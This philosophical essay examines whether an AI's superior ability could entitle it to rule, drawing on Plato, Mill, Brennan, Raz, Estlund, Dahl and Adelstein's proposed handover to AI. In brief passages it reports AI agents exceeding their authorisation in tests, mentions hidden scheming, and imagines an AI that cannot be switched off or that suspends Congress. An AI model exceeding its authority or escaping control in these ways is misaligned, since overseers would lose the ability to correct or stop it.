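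Plato's *Politeia* compares a skilled ruler to a ship's pilot and a doctor. In one translation, the true pilot will steer "whether other people like or not", which sounds like an entitlement to rule. Socrates goes on to say, in Paul Shorey's translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), that pilots don't naturally beg sailors to let them rule, and that people who need a ruler should go to someone who knows how to govern, as a sick man goes to the doctor's door. This comparison supports the weaker claim that people ought to authorise a skilled ruler, since a patient chooses to see a doctor and can also choose to leave.

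A few pages later, Plato describes a man who looks after a large, strong animal. The man has learned which sounds calm it and which enrage it, and he calls this knowledge wisdom. He says that whatever pleases the animal is good. Plato was attacking teachers who repeated the crowd's opinions, but the description also fits chatbots that flatter their users. Plato's argument would support rule by an AI only if it knew what was good for people as well as what they liked to hear.

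The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought better judgement earned people more influence over government, but not control of it. He wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and educated people to have more than one. In an 1859 pamphlet he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he added that the extra votes must never let the educated outvote everyone else. For example, if a town had 80 labourers with one vote each and 20 doctors with six each, the doctors would break Mill's limit by outvoting the labourers 120 to 80.

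Mill also imagined a ruler of superhuman mental energy who managed everything for a passive people. He thought the people would stop thinking about public affairs, because nothing would depend on what they thought. An instrumentalist has to count this as a bad result, even if the ruler's decisions are excellent.

### Brennan's juries

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Jason Brennan begins with the people who have to obey. He imagines three juries that each convict a defendant. One ignored the trial, one relied on conspiracy theories, and one convicted the defendant because he was a Muslim. Brennan thinks that nobody may knowingly enforce such a verdict and that the defendant has no duty to accept it, even if he is guilty.

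He generalises this into the competence principle, under which it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Government decisions can have these effects, and citizens can't opt out of them, so Brennan applies the principle to both officials and voters. He favours a moderate form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, and discusses making people pass an exam before they vote. He accepts that such an exam might be unjust too, but thinks it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

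The principle limits who may rule, but it does not entitle competent people to rule. Brennan says that experts need not be bosses and that his argument leaves open whether anyone should be. Suppose we could score competence out of 100, and the principle required 60. If voters score 65 and a machine scores 95, both pass, and the machine's extra 30 points give it no claim to rule. If voters score 55, they fail, but a committee of civil servants that scores 70 passes along with the machine, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

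Anyone who uses the competence principle to justify rule by AI would have to show that there must be a ruler and that every human arrangement, including people with AI advisers, fails the principle's test. The evidence from asylum courts suggests that some human decisions fail badly, but it is far from showing that all of them do.

The principle would also restrict an AI government, because it applies to each decision separately. If a careless jury convicts a man, a court can't justify the verdict by saying that the same jurors did well in their other cases. An AI government likewise could not defend a careless decision by pointing to its excellent average. Someone would need to find such decisions and have the power to cancel them.

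### Adelstein's case for a handover

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) argues that most high-stakes decisions should eventually pass to AI. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under the name Bentham's Bulldog while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

He expects AI to surpass people in virtue, intellectual competence and speed. Evolution did not select human character for morality, whereas developers can aim to make AI honest and compassionate, and he sees no clear limit to how far they could succeed. Advanced AI will also create very hard problems, such as how to share out resources in space without a wasteful race for them. Some may need answers faster than any human could give them.

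This argument is stronger than the one from speed, stamina and calm because it assumes the AI is also virtuous, with better aims than ours, so the worry about a fast official with bad aims doesn't apply.

Adelstein wants AI rulers to keep reasoning about morality instead of preserving today's values. Past societies fought needless wars, tortured prisoners and oppressed people over their race or religion, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no serious moral mistakes. He doesn't want a handover yet, though. Before AI makes most critical decisions, he wants it to meet six conditions:

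- It is aligned. Strong evidence shows that it isn't secretly scheming, either because it behaves well when it has the chance to misbehave or because researchers have examined its internal workings.
- It is good at philosophy. It wants to find moral truths, sometimes holds views that people don't, and changes its mind in response to evidence.
- It avoids lock-in, meaning that it does not try to make its present values permanent.
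- It is coherent. Its preferences stay fairly stable and change only for good reasons.
- It is intelligent enough for the decisions people give it, and vastly more intelligent than people before it makes most of them.
- It has passed tests. It has done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and there has been a period in which people made high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with it.

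Today's systems do not meet these conditions. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authorisation during tests in 2026, which is evidence against their being aligned. Adelstein says that Claude is not coherent enough to be president. If it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

The condition about philosophy may be the hardest to check. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better than the best humans. But he wants AI in charge partly because it might be right where people are wrong. When it disagreed with the philosophers, they would have to judge whether it had discovered something or made a mistake. A podcast summary from Forethought raises the same problem. The check might still work, because a good argument can persuade people who initially rejected its conclusion, but a persuasive AI could also do that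 with a bad argument.

Adelstein also considers a compromise in which people consult AI but keep the final say. He accepts this as a temporary stage, but says that in the long run it would be like giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would only make Carlsen play worse.

The comparison works for chess because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A veto over a ruler also protects people if the ruler's aims differ from theirs. Suppose an official wrongly blocks ten good decisions for every disaster she prevents. Her veto is still worth having if one disaster does more harm than ten good decisions do good, and a government with an army can easily cause a disaster that large.

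Most of the essay supports the claim that people ought to authorise AI to rule. Adelstein imagines that people might come to trust it, that groups with rival moral views might agree to let it decide, or that governments might give AIs political rights. But he also thinks people would ignore some of its most important advice, such as to take the suffering of wild animals seriously, and he counts this against leaving people in charge. If people refused a handover because they rejected such advice, he might be able to show that they had made a terrible mistake, but he would need a further argument to show that the AI had a right to take over anyway.

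### The state as a contractor

Scott Alexander's case for a handover depends less on moral discovery than on what a state is for. On Astral Codex Ten, he contrasts a nationalist outlook, in which people want a leader of their own kind, with a liberal one, in which the state exists to help individuals achieve their goals. On the liberal view, the state supplies order, coordination and redistribution as a contractor supplies rubbish collection. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly, cities would eventually use them, and Alexander thinks the same reasoning should apply to legislators.

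One of his proposals keeps voters closely involved. Each citizen trains an AI on their political views, perhaps by filling in a questionnaire. The AIs then negotiate and vote as the citizens would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare. Any citizen can step in and vote personally.

Another proposal, from Alexander, would make military robots loyal to democracy instead of to a president. He argues that a would-be tyrant currently needs workers and soldiers, who may refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced them, a few officials could seize power without anyone else's help, so he wants the machines to refuse to help a tyrant. Because this argument is about preventing tyranny, it could persuade someone who doubts that AI would make better laws.

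The contractor comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a ruler must be human, but it is less helpful on who has the right to rule. People broadly agree on what a clean street looks like, but not on how much the state should redistribute. A contractor also has a customer, and a firm that would do better than the current one may deserve the next contract, but it can't start work without being hired and bill every household. If the state is a service provider, citizens have a good claim to be the customer, with the power to hire and dismiss it.

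### Raz on 70% and 90%

The philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain how an authority's skill could create a duty to obey it. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls this the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority.

Suppose Maria has good reason to pay the correct amount of tax. She gets it right 70% of the time when she works it out alone, and 90% of the time when she follows a directive from an AI tax office. On Raz's view, the directive may then bind her on that matter. It replaces her own calculation, rather than being advice for her to weigh.

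Suppose that Maria and an AI answer 100 questions with two possible answers each. Maria is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both are right on 63 questions and both are wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 34, where the AI is right 27 times and Maria 7 times. Maria gets 90 right if she always follows the AI, 70 if she trusts herself whenever they disagree, and about 80 if she tosses a coin over each disagreement. Unless she can tell which disagreements she is right about, overruling the AI lowers her score on average.

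A person given a directive will sometimes recognise that it is wrong. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gives the example of a long sum in which exactly one number has a decimal fraction. Anyone can tell, without doing the addition, that a whole-number answer is wrong. Raz leaves open whether a directive still binds when it is clearly wrong.

This kind of authority varies by person and by subject. An accountant who gets 95% of her tax questions right has no reason of this kind to follow an AI that gets 90%. Maria may have a duty to follow the same AI on tax but not on what to eat. In a master's thesis, Coke (2018) worries that Raz's theory therefore lets people obey selectively. Selective obedience is a problem for a state, which claims authority over everyone in its territory.

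The need for coordination fills some of the gaps. Even an excellent driver needs to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, so the traffic authority can bind her too. But an authority can coordinate people only if they follow it, so a brilliant machine that everyone ignores can't do this in place of an ordinary government that people already obey.

Raz also requires that directives rest on reasons that already apply to the people who must follow them. An AI that set Maria's tax to benefit its manufacturer would fail this test. Following the authority must also be better than deciding for oneself. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this condition with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about toys loses nothing by leaving the decision to the board.

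Choosing a husband is different. Even if an AI were right 90% of the time about which suitor would make Maria happy, and she were right only 70% of the time, she could still have good reason to choose for herself, because people partly make their lives their own through choices like this. Placani objects that people may be unable to compare the value of getting such a choice right with the value of making it themselves. Citizens may face the same difficulty if they value shaping their own laws.

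Finally, Raz says people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Maria could test the tax AI on 20 old cases with known answers. If it were no better than she is, it would get 18 or more right only about 4% of the time, so a score of 18 would be good evidence that it was better. Nobody could test an AI's decisions about going to war this way, because nobody has 20 such cases with settled answers.

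Kirby finds Raz inconsistent about whether an authority binds people only if they believe it passes his test. If so, a machine has no authority over sincere doubters, however good it is. If not, a machine could bind people who see no reason to trust it, and it becomes hard to maintain Raz's claim that people under authority still rely on their own judgement.

Other critics think Raz leaves out the relationship between ruler and ruled. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the benefit of following someone is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Maria might get rich by obeying a shrewd neighbour about her savings, but that gives him no right to demand her obedience. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether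 consent or membership of a community might supply the missing relationship. According to Kirby, Raz lets consent settle the matter only when an authority already comes close to passing his test.

Raz's theory is the best support for step 5 because it explains how skill could create a duty without assuming that the skilled are entitled to rule. But the authority it gives a machine would be strongest on technical questions with checkable answers and weakest on the questions that divide political parties.

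### Threats too fast for people

Some threats may leave no time for a human decision. A cyberattack could spread through a power grid before an engineer has finished reading the first alarm. Machines can react faster than people, and if only a machine could keep the power on in hospitals, it would be hard to object to letting it try.

Some machines already have such powers. The American F-16 fighter has a system that takes over the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has blacked out. The system pulls the plane up and then returns control to the pilot, and nobody concludes from this that it should also choose the mission.

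Functionalist theories of the state offer a broader argument from necessity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that some goals, such as security or basic justice, are so urgent that a state may rule without consent if its rule is necessary to achieve them. Being necessary is a much higher standard than being better. If a human government with good defensive software could stop the cyberattack, this argument would not give an AI government the right to replace it, even if the AI would stop the attack slightly better.

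John Simmons's objection to these theories is also a problem for AI rule. Amnesty International protects human rights, but it can't demand dues from people who never joined, because they are free to support another good cause instead. Similarly, if three companies' AIs could each protect the grid, the need for protection would not establish which one people must obey. Functionalists reply that a state is special because its laws on property and contracts settle what people owe each other. That may be true, but it favours the institutions that already make those laws.

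A real emergency can justify letting a machine act without asking first, but only for as long as the emergency lasts. A passer-by who grabs the wheel of a bus in an emergency may steer only until it stops. The Roman Republic gave a dictator a particular task and at most six months to do it. A law could similarly let an AI disconnect a substation but not arrest anyone. It could also require a public review each time the AI used this power, and expire unless legislators renewed it.

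A supporter of AI rule could reply that the emergencies may never end. Adelstein expects rapid technological progress to require a large number of very fast decisions, so powers granted until the danger passed might become permanent. This could justify giving AI a permanent role, but that role need not include governing, just as fire brigades are permanent but don't govern. People can take months to decide what a machine must protect and what it may never sacrifice, and the machine can then act within those limits in milliseconds. Some of the need for speed would also come from other AI systems, which governments could slow down.

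The power to revoke an AI's authority has to work in practice as well as in law. Rome's six-month limit on dictatorships did not stop Julius Caesar, who had an army behind him, from becoming dictator for life. If an AI ran the army and the power grid, the right to dismiss it would be of little use unless people could also switch it off. Adelstein says that an early handover should ideally be reversible, with humans able to retake control through a legal process like a constitutional convention.

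According to Forethought's summary, he also discussed the alternative, which is to "tie ourselves to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who was tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But he gave the order himself, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed.

### Which port to sail to

In 1956, the philosopher Renford Bambrough objected to Plato's parable of the ship's pilot. He argued that the pilot's knowledge of the winds and stars lets him get a ship to port but doesn't tell him which port the passengers should visit. Speed and intelligence help a ruler find the means to an end, but much of politics is about which ends to pursue and how much to give up for each.

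In a post on the blog Econlib (2016), an economist makes a similar point about medicines. Regulators may know more than patients about how safe a drug is, but each patient knows best how much risk she would accept in return for relief. One reader replied that he couldn't possibly study millions of drugs and was happy to delegate much of this choice. His authorisation justifies delegation in his own case, but the economist answered that it did not justify forcing the same choice on people who disagreed.

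A city can't let every resident choose a separate budget, though. Suppose it has £10 million to spend on health. A stroke unit would add 500 years of healthy life, all for people outside the poorest district. New clinics would add 400 years, all for people in the poorest district, who die ten years younger on average. The stroke unit is the better choice if every year counts equally, but the clinics are better, by 800 to 500, if a year for someone in the poorest district counts double.

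An AI might correct the forecasts. It might also find a plan that nobody had considered, such as a smaller stroke unit with mobile clinics, which would add 420 years in the poorest district and 300 elsewhere. That plan is best whether all years count equally, for a total of 720, or the poorest district's count double, for a total of 1,140. Finding a better plan can therefore settle some disagreements about goals, which counts in favour of machines. But once the AI has found every such improvement, any remaining choice will leave some people better off and others worse off, and forecasts can't determine how much extra weight the poorest should get.

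Some disagreements about ends are much larger. Adelstein discusses one between totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and critical-level theories, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a ruler creates a million people with a welfare of 5 each. This is a gain of 5 million under totalism but a loss of 5 million under a simple critical-level theory, which subtracts 10 from each person's welfare.

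A moral realist thinks that questions like these have correct answers, whatever anyone believes. Suppose the AI's answer is that a year in the poorest district should count 1.1 times as much as a year elsewhere. The clinics then score 440 and lose. A realist could treat this answer as evidence, and give it a lot of weight if the AI had reasoned well about other moral questions. She would still have trouble checking it, because nothing that happened later would show whether 1.1 was right. And even a correct answer would not by itself entitle the AI to impose it, just as a correct diagnosis doesn't entitle a doctor to operate without the patient's consent.

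An anti-realist denies that there is a correct weight to discover. She would say the verdict came from values that the AI got from its training or developed from there. The AI could still help voters by showing them that doubling the weight conflicts with something else they believe, or by predicting what they would choose after a year of careful thought. But it couldn't claim to have found a fact that settles the matter.

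This affects Raz's theory too. Kirby describes Raz as a realist about reasons, and a machine can be right about ends 90% of the time only if questions about ends have right answers. An anti-realist could still count how often the machine helps people achieve what they care about, but that would measure its skill at finding means.

If moral truths exist, Adelstein wants AI to follow them. If they don't, he wants it to decide as a parliament would, with seats given to the moral views people would hold after ideal reflection, in proportion to their support. Suppose that after such reflection 60% of the city would count all years equally and 40% would count the poorest district's years double. If the parliament votes by majority, the stroke unit wins. If it averages the two weights in proportion to seats, the poorest district's years count 1.4 times, and the clinics win by 560 weighted years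 to 500. People would therefore have to agree on how the parliament should decide before they could accept its answer as a fair compromise.

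## Why knowing better may not entitle anyone to command

One way to reject step 5 is to say that political questions have no right answers, so nobody can know them better than anyone else. David Estlund, the philosopher who named the expert/boss fallacy, takes a harder route. He breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on who makes them.
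2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. Those people should therefore rule.

As Trejo-Mathys explains in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. If a majority votes to jail a man for his religion, the vote doesn't make the decision right, so there must be some standard apart from the vote. And if some outcomes are better than others, it would be strange if every citizen were equally good at bringing them about. Accepting both claims also makes Estlund's argument more durable, because an argument that AI isn't wise enough to rule would fail as soon as somebody built one that was.

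Estlund put his objection to the third claim most bluntly during a 2006 debate in Cato Unbound, an online magazine: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowledge gives someone a right to rule only if we add a premise, such as that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. But then we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else just by deciding whether Catholicism was true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, no one else would need to agree. Estlund thinks the premise is no better when the experts are economists, and it isn't obviously better when they are machines.

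He does not rely on the easier objection that many heads are better than one. Aristotle thought even the wisest few would decide better with other people's help, much as the best student in a class would lose a quiz to a team of the top five. But rulers can listen to everyone and still keep the vote to themselves. Aristotle also made an exception for someone so far above the rest that consulting them would do more harm than good. He thought such a person ought to rule, and that it would be ridiculous for others to claim authority over him. Supporters of AI rule can say this describes the AI they expect, so their opponents need an argument that would work even if they were right about the AI.

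### Who certifies the machine

Estlund argues that a claim to rule must be acceptable from every qualified point of view. "Qualified" means roughly "reasonable", so this requirement is weaker than everyone's consent. *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003) gives examples of objections that don't count, such as complaining that an arrangement fails to make you king or gives too much power to the fairies. But a mistaken objection can still count. Someone who doubts that the pope has special moral knowledge is neither crazy nor vicious, even if the pope does have it.

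Estlund tests the requirement on Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because hardly anyone denies that education helps people govern. A sceptic could still suspect that educated people share some other trait that cancels the benefit. If they are disproportionately rich and white, the government could give the extra votes to a sample of educated people that matches the population by class and race. It could make the same correction for religion. But the sceptic might also suspect that the sample contains a higher proportion of racists than the population does, which nobody can realistically test, or that it has a damaging trait no one has thought of yet. Estlund thinks even this last suspicion can be reasonable, given the history of governments that privileged some citizens over others.

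Suppose a company tests its AI on 1,000 past policy decisions, and the AI gets 940 right while the best human minister gets 700. Somebody had to write the answer key. Writing it is easy if the question was whether a bridge would hold, but if the question was whether to close a rural hospital, the key depends on how much its author thinks a longer ambulance journey matters. If another AI wrote the key, somebody would have to certify that AI too.

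A person could also reasonably doubt that the test would catch every bias. Karvonen and Marks found a hiring bias that had not shown up in simple tests, which is the kind of hidden defect that Estlund's sceptic worries about.

Researchers can examine a machine far more closely than a social class. They can give it the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and study its internal activity. Enough of these tests would make some doubts unreasonable. Already, nobody can reasonably deny that the best chess programs play better than people. Estlund only conjectures that no claim to superior political wisdom would be generally acceptable, and an AI with a long public record might disprove this for a narrow subject such as flood forecasting. It would have much more trouble with questions where people disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

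The requirement is open to challenge. Estlund admits that he offers no argument for counting doubts about the pope as qualified, and no general account of which objections qualify. In his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), he notes that one critic called a key feature of the requirement a "stipulation", and answers that defending each step of an argument is only one way to defend the whole approach.

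Applying the requirement to itself raises a further problem. Someone who thinks that knowing the truth is enough to justify ruling will reject the requirement, so it fails its own test if her view counts as qualified. Estlund therefore treats her view as unqualified and accepts that this excludes his main opponent by definition. This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because any principle for living with disagreement has to exclude people who reject living with disagreement, but it won't persuade a convinced Platonist.

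### Caplan's bossy majority

Estlund's opponent in the 2006 debate was the economist Bryan Caplan, who believes that voters are systematically irrational about economics. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority*, Caplan replied that majorities boss people about too. He argued that if a panel of economists stops the majority from imposing a tariff, the panel protects consumers from being bossed. He added that if it's arrogant to command people because you know better, it's much more arrogant to command them when you don't.

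In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people but said that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that "because I know best" makes anyone a legitimate boss, whether an economist, the pope or his own mother. Caplan found "because I know best" a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". According to Cato Unbound, he also suspected that Estlund's argument was circular, because the requirement would automatically favour democracy if popular views counted as reasonable. Caplan considers the average American's economic views at least moderately crazy and vicious, and he asked how wrong a majority could be before it lost its right to rule.

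In *Democratic Authority Within Limits* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that a majority may not boil anyone in oil, but that it is hard to say where the limits of its authority are and why. He insists only that a majority's being mistaken is not always enough to justify overruling it. He also agrees with Caplan that the quality of decisions matters. In *Knowing and Ruling*, also in Cato Unbound, he argues that people who talk and think together can do better than chance, and that this case for democracy does not require anyone to rank citizens by wisdom.

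Caplan is right that outnumbering people is a weak justification on its own. But his tariff example supports limits on what a government may do, which a constitution or a court could impose. It is a better argument for an AI that blocks bad laws than for one that writes laws, and someone would still have to give the AI that veto. Caplan later praised Brennan, in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, for objecting to incompetent rulers without committing the expert/boss fallacy.

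### An objection that might defeat democracy too

In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's sceptic could object to democracy in the same way. He proposes that an objection to one form of government is unsound if it would rule out every plausible form.

Mulligan starts with one of the best arguments for large electorates, Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, each is right 52% of the time, and their errors are independent. With more than about 2,633 voters, the majority is more likely to be right than a despot who is right 98% of the time. But if a shared bias lowered each voter's accuracy to 48%, a majority of 2,633 voters would be right only about 2% of the time.

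Mulligan thinks a reasonable person could believe that real voters have biases this damaging. He cites Caplan's research on public hostility to markets and foreigners, and studies suggesting that racism reduced Barack Obama's vote in 2008. If reasonable doubt about the rulers' biases is enough to disqualify a form of government, it disqualifies democracy too.

Estlund anticipated this reply in *Democratic Authority* (2008), which Mulligan quotes. Someone who loses a vote is subject to the majority on that decision, but unequal votes formally and permanently subject some people to others. Estlund argues that this extra form of rule needs an extra justification that universal suffrage doesn't need. Mulligan answers that Mill's scheme also gives everyone a vote, that citizens already live under agencies they barely control, and that the natural default would be no government.

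These answers work better for Mill's scheme than for rule by AI. Mill's labourer had one vote and might earn another through education, but no citizen could become the AI by studying. Someone outvoted on a new road may win next month's vote on schools, but nobody could outvote an AI that ruled by right of skill. Agencies also differ from such an AI because they act under laws that legislators can repeal. And if the default is no government, an AI has to justify its power just as elected politicians do. Even if Mulligan has refuted Estlund's objection, he has not shown that superior knowledge gives anyone a right to rule.

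He is more persuasive when he says that a reasonable objection needs some evidence, which a suspicion of an unknown bias lacks. By that standard, experiments like the one on hiring might be enough to support an objection to an AI ruler, but the mere possibility that something is wrong with it would not.

In *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that greater expertise does not always justify greater authority, but for a different reason. He argues that different rulers may have different options, so a ruler who chooses poorly from a good set can still get a better result than one who makes the best choice from a bad set. He also argues that Estlund overlooks some plausible kinds of epistocracy and does not rule all of them out.

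Suppose a town needs to save water in a drought. Residents trust their elected council enough to report leaks and accept rationing, so the council can choose between plans that would save 60, 80 or 100 million litres. It mistakenly chooses the plan that saves 80. If an AI had taken over, resentful residents would have hidden their leaks, and the best available plan would have saved 70. The AI would have correctly chosen that plan, but the town would still have saved less water than under the council. This objection is useful because even an instrumentalist, who judges rulers by their results, has to accept it. But it depends on how people react, and two hostile communities might cooperate more with an impartial machine than with each other.

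### Newton at the Mint

Step 5 would also apply to human beings. If superior ability gave someone a right to rule, the ablest people would already be entitled to command everyone else. Thomas Jefferson rejected this idea in a letter of 25 February 1809, which Monticello publishes as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*. Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton had a better mind than other people, but "he was not therefore Lord of the person or property of others."

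Thomas Jefferson had expressed doubts that Black people were as intelligent as white people, and Grégoire, a French bishop, sent him a book about Black writers. Jefferson replied that he hoped to see his doubts refuted, but that people's talents did not determine their rights in any case. Later that year, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, he rejected Grégoire's view that race had no bearing on intelligence. He also kept hundreds of people enslaved, plainly violating the principle he had stated to Grégoire. But the principle is sound, and it would still apply if AI surpassed everyone in intelligence, because it does not depend on all minds being equal.

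Governing people is different from owning them, as a supporter of AI rule could point out, but Newton's intelligence did not entitle him to set his neighbours' taxes either. He gained power over some people when the Crown made him warden of the Royal Mint in 1696, and he pursued counterfeiters, at least one of whom was hanged. His ability was a good reason to appoint him, but his powers came from the appointment. Leibniz, a similarly brilliant mathematician, held no such post and could not have had forgers arrested in London.

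Another reply is that the gap between AI and people may be much larger than the gap between Newton and his neighbours, and parents do have authority over toddlers. But a professor has no more authority over her toddler than a baker has over his, and a genius next door has none over either child. Parents have authority mainly because toddlers can't run their own lives, and adults can still run theirs when something cleverer comes along. Whether a mind far above ours would have a higher moral standing is a separate question.

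Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a related argument about strength in *The Social Contract* (1762). If being strongest gave someone a right to rule, he wrote, the right would pass to anyone who became stronger. A robber with a pistol can make you hand over your purse, but you have no duty to do so if you can keep it.

If intelligence gave a right to rule, the right would pass to each cleverer model on the day of its release, just as a right based on force would pass to whoever was stronger. A lawful ruler could become a usurper overnight, and companies would argue over test scores to settle whom citizens had to obey. The comparison with force isn't perfect, because a robber's pistol gives no reason to think he is right, while knowledge does give people a reason to listen, though that is different from a duty to obey.

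### Dahl's guardians

The American political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship". In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that guardians would need to understand what is good, want to pursue it, and have the technical knowledge to achieve it. He doubted that any group of people would have all three qualities and keep them once in power. Experts usually know only one field well, power tempts rulers to serve themselves, and history suggests that rulers neglect people who have no vote.

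A machine might avoid many of these problems. It could be an expert in every field at once, with no family to enrich and no need to hand power to a worse successor in old age. If developers had aligned it successfully, Dahl's warning about corruption would mostly not apply, although they would still have to convince the public that they had succeeded.

Dahl's other points do not depend on human failings. He distinguished between delegating a decision, as a patient does with a surgeon, and giving up control over it. He also thought that political decisions involve risks and trade-offs that expertise can't settle. Suppose one flood defence would certainly save 100 homes, while another has an even chance of saving 220 or none. The second saves 110 on average, and an AI might calculate this perfectly. A town could still choose the first without making an arithmetic mistake, if it decided that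 saving ten more homes on average was not worth the risk of saving none.

Finally, Dahl, like Mill, valued self-government partly because people develop by taking responsibility for their decisions. This objection to rule by a guardian would hold even if the guardian were perfect.

### An AI runs for president

Consent might give a machine authority even if ability can't. If two companies agreed to let an AI settle a dispute between them, its ruling would bind both, even if a human arbitrator would have been wiser, but it would not bind a third company that never agreed. A state would therefore need the consent of everyone it governed, and staying in the country doesn't amount to consent. In 1748 David Hume compared treating it as consent to saying that a man had consented to a captain's rule when others had carried him aboard asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone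 living under an AI that controlled the banks, hospitals and food supply might have little more choice than that man.

Estlund suggests that a person may be bound by an authority without consenting to it, if refusing consent would be wrong. For example, if a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, he can't escape the duty just by rejecting her authority. A supporter of AI rule could argue that it would be just as wrong to refuse an excellent government. But this argument works only if the AI is as good as claimed, which people could reasonably doubt. The flight attendant's authority also doesn't depend on her being the most capable person there, since one of the passengers may be a surgeon who knows far more about injuries.

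Lawful appointment is a more familiar source of authority. Unelected judges and central bankers can make binding decisions because a law created their posts and someone with the power to appoint them did so. A law could give an AI a post in the same way, but nobody can hand over powers they don't have. A town council could appoint an AI to set parking charges, but not to command the army.

Election would give an AI a broader claim to rule. Scott Alexander imagines a perfectly aligned AI running for president, which would need a constitutional amendment because the American constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen at least 35 years old. OSET Institute's *AI Serving Elected Office* calculates that VIC, the chatbot in the Cheyenne mayoral race, could claim a birth date no earlier than November 2022, so it would be too young until 2057. An experimental campaign called Claude2028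 already exists, and Muir describes it as harmless fun in *The AI candidate running for the White House*.

Suppose Alexander's AI candidate wins by 54% to 46%. On inauguration day it gains the authority to command the army, although it is no more intelligent than it was the day before, when it could only advise. If it had lost to a dull former governor, she would have gained that authority instead. So the AI's authority comes from the vote, and its ability is only a reason to vote for it.

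An instrumentalist may reply that elections matter only because they tend to produce decent governments. Brennan would add that a hopelessly incompetent winner should not rule, but his principle does not entitle a more competent loser to the office.

The election also avoids the problem of certifying the AI. The 46% who voted against it may reasonably doubt that it is aligned. They don't need to agree that it is the wisest candidate, only that it won fairly, as they would with a human president they distrusted. Simmons would object that they never consented to its rule, but the same is true of people who voted against a human president. The result would carry much less weight if the AI had manipulated voters. A perfectly aligned candidate would not do that, but voters would need good evidence that this one hadn't.

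Winning a presidential election would give the AI only a president's powers for one term. Whether people could make it leave office afterward is a separate problem. Even if the AI correctly calculated that suspending Congress would save 10,000 lives, it would have no authority to do so.

Its developer might also offer to replace it with a better version halfway through the term. The reasoning of step 5 would give the new version a stronger claim to the presidency. But voters elected the old one, and a human president can't hand her job to someone cleverer. Unless the amendment allowed upgrades, the new version would have to wait for the next election.

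## Whether superior abilities bring superior moral status

A supporter of AI rule who gives up on step 5 could still argue from moral status, the standing that makes a being's interests or choices count morally in their own right. Step 5 is usually about benefit, since a ruler who governs better presumably does more for the people it governs. The supporter could instead claim that a sufficiently superior being counts for more than a human does, so humans should give way to it whether or not they gain anything. This claim leads towards successionism rather than a handover.

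### What people do to sheep

Most people already act as if something like this were true of animals. Farmers decide where sheep live, which of them breed and when they die, and a common justification is that people are cleverer than sheep. If a machine were as far above people as people are above sheep, consistency would seem to require people to accept similar treatment:

1. Humans may control animals because humans have superior abilities.
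2. If superior abilities justify control in one case, they justify it in every case.
3. Some AI has, or will have, abilities far superior to human ones.
4. So that AI may control humans.

One answer is that the first premise is false because much of what people do to animals is wrong. If a pig's suffering matters in its own right, a farmer's superior intelligence doesn't justify keeping it in a cramped cage. Consistency would then require people to treat pigs better, not to accept similar treatment from AI. But this answer is awkward for anyone who eats pork, and it doesn't cover kinder forms of control, such as fencing a dog away from a motorway.

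Another answer is that the relevant difference is moral agency. People can understand reasons, make promises and answer for what they do. A sheep can't make promises at all, so it differs from a person in kind and not just in degree. An AI might be a much better moral agent than people, but people would still be moral agents, so its superiority would not put them in the sheep's position.

Newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities aren't moral agents either, but hardly anyone thinks we may treat them as livestock. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan asks whether common beliefs about animals, fetuses and such people are consistent, and argues that the possibility of genetic enhancement makes some of the problems worse. So it is safer to claim only that moral agency is enough to protect a being from this kind of control, and to leave open what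 else might be.

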